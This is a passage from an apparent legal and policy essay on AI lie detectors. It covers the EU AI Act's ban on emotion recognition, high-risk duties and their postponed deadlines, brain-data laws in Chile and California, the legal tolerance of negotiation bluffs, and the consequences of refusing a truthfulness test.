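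The ban could cover some lie detectors. The law firm Freshfields explains that the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to inferring intentions, but only from biometric data such as facial expressions, body movements or typing patterns. A camera system marketed as showing whether a job applicant intended to deceive the interviewer would probably be illegal, while a program that assessed the applicant's written answers probably would not be. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text as outside the ban. This gap is awkward because researchers have mostly used written and transcribed statements to build detectors.

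The ban also protects workers but not customers. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that a call centre may monitor its callers' emotions if it has safeguards against monitoring its staff. The ban could therefore stop a car dealer from reading its salespeople's faces but not its buyers' faces, although the buyers may have more to lose in a negotiation.

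Wolters Kluwer attributes the workplace ban partly to doubts about the technology, including the "limited reliability" mentioned in the Act, and partly to the unequal power of employers and workers. A reliable detector would resolve the doubts about reliability but give employers even more power over workers.

The Act is more permissive towards police and border agencies. It classes their AI polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk, which means they are allowed under certain conditions if other laws permit them. One example in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, guidance from the European Commission, is a system that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour during an interview and gives the border guard a credibility indicator. The Commission's guidance on policing includes systems that read a suspect's facial micro-expressions or pupils during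 questioning.

A police system that transcribes an interview and marks changes in pitch or speed falls outside the polygraph category if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, although it may still count as emotion recognition. The AI Act Service Desk's distinction is reasonable, but officers may use the marks to judge truthfulness themselves. A machine that highlights every nervous answer could influence an interrogation almost as much as one that labels those answers as lies.

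The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, testing accuracy and arranging human oversight. They were due to apply to these detectors from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

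A detector already in use by December 2027 will have to meet these duties only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A border agency that installs a detector in late 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the duties apply, though other laws, including those on data protection, would still restrict its use.

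Most of these duties would do little to stop the use of a reliable detector. An accurate machine would pass an accuracy test more easily, and a human supervisor would have less reason to overrule it. If Europeans object to a government reading travellers' beliefs correctly, they will need a rule about which questions the government may ask.

### Brain data

A few governments have started to protect brain data directly. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator with one of its headsets.

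California added "neural data" to its consumer privacy law in 2024. The term covers information from measuring the nervous system, but not information inferred from other sources. The provision would therefore apply to a company that scanned a customer's brain to learn what he would pay for a car, but not to one that learned the same thing from his emails, although the customer would lose just as much money in both cases.

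In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. The recommendation is not binding, and it mainly addresses technology that measures or alters the nervous system. But its reasons are mostly about freedom of thought and mental privacy, so they would matter more as such devices improved.

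Laws on brain data may protect the wrong thing, because AI may be able to infer people's thoughts from their words alone. Lawmakers worry about brain scanners because these seem the most direct way to read a mind. A law that protected mental privacy more fully would have to cover inferences made by machine about someone's thoughts, whatever data they were based on. Such a law would be hard to write without also banning the everyday inferences people make about each other's thoughts.

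### Permission to bluff

Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to someone on the other side. But a comment on the rule says that, by convention, statements about price, value or what settlement a party would accept usually do not count as statements of material fact. So the lawyer for Schelling's house buyer could tell the seller that the buyer would not pay more than $16,000, even though he would pay $20,000.

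The association's guidance suggests that a lawyer may say a company does not want to pay more than a certain amount, even if its board has authorised more, but may not say that the board has formally refused to pay more.

The law of fraud draws a similar line for everyone else. In *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* (1991), G. Richard Shell explains that fraud generally requires a knowing misstatement of a material fact, and a victim who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Lying about the most one would pay or the least one would accept usually isn't fraud, but lying about a rival offer might be. In a 1952 case, a Massachusetts court let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented another tenant willing to pay $10,000 a year.

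The law tolerates bluffing but still treats intentions as facts that a person can lie about. In an English case from 1885, company directors borrowed money from investors by saying they would use it to improve the business, when they meant to pay off debts. The court held them liable, and Lord Justice Bowen remarked that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Courts excuse bluffs about price largely because experienced negotiators expect them and do not rely on them.

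A perfect detector would make this permission almost worthless, since a bluff is useful only if the other side might believe it. If a detector caught 75% of lies, a quarter of bluffs would still get through, so the permission would keep some value. But the law might then become stricter. If sellers came to trust statements that had passed a test, a buyer whose bluff went undetected would deceive them more thoroughly than he could today, and a court could more easily find that the seller had reasonably relied on the buyer's statement.

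Lawyers must make reasonable efforts to keep their clients' information confidential, and that usually includes a client's limit, the worst terms the client would accept. Today a lawyer can protect the limit by bluffing. If the other side had a good detector, the bluff could give the limit away, so a careful lawyer would have to refuse to answer questions about it or ask the client not to tell them what it is.

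Even where negotiators are allowed to bluff, few laws give them a right not to be read. California comes close by forbidding anyone to examine the stress in another person's voice to judge their truthfulness without their prior written consent. This would stop a seller from secretly running a voice-based detector on a buyer during a phone call, but it might not cover a detector that used only a transcript. In the European Union, businesses that use AI to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data must generally tell the people whose data they analyze. Neither rule would stop a seller from openly refusing to negotiate with buyers who don't agree to the test.

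### When refusing counts against you

A right to refuse a test is worth much less if the other side can treat refusal as a sign of guilt. The law on this varies widely between situations.

| Situation | What can follow from refusing |
|---|---|
| US court-martial, lie test | The court may not hear about the refusal |
| US criminal trial, defendant does not testify | The prosecutor may not suggest that silence shows guilt |
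| US civil case, party claims the privilege | The judge or jury may generally hold it against them |
| English criminal trial, defendant stays silent | The jury may sometimes hold it against them, but may not convict on that alone |
| US drunk-driving case, blood alcohol test | The prosecutor may be able to use the refusal as evidence |
| England, sex offender released with a polygraph condition | The offender may go back to prison |
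| Most private jobs in the US | The employer may not punish the refusal |
| Private US jobs exempt from the polygraph law | The employer may act on the refusal only with other grounds |
| Private sale | The other party may usually walk away or ask for more money |

The law treats silence in a criminal case differently from refusal of a blood test partly because it distinguishes testimonial from physical evidence. In 1983 the US Supreme Court reasoned that because a state could lawfully force a driver to take a blood test, it could also let him choose whether to take it and use his refusal against him. If courts classed a lie test as physical evidence, suspects might therefore lose both the right to refuse it and the protection against having their refusal used at trial. They should keep both if courts classed it as testimonial.

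Under European data protection law, consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse without suffering for it. A worker who agrees to a lie test to keep her job has probably not given valid consent. But an employer or government may have another legal basis for using her data, so this rule alone would not always prevent the test.

People may also volunteer for tests, and unravelling then puts pressure on everyone who does not. Peppet describes a website where job applicants could add a verified drug test to their records. Honest applicants could do the same with a lie test. The American polygraph law guards against that pressure by barring employers from accepting lie test results, even from applicants who offer them. Honest applicants therefore have little reason to take a test, and nobody can infer much about those who have not.

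A similar rule would be hard to apply to ordinary bargaining. Suppose the law forbade a house seller from penalizing a buyer for refusing a lie test. She could still turn down his offer and say she had hoped for more money, and he would have trouble proving that his refusal had influenced her. A detector might help enforce the rule, since a court could use it when asking her whether the refusal had mattered. But she would have to answer the court's questions, and she might honestly not know.
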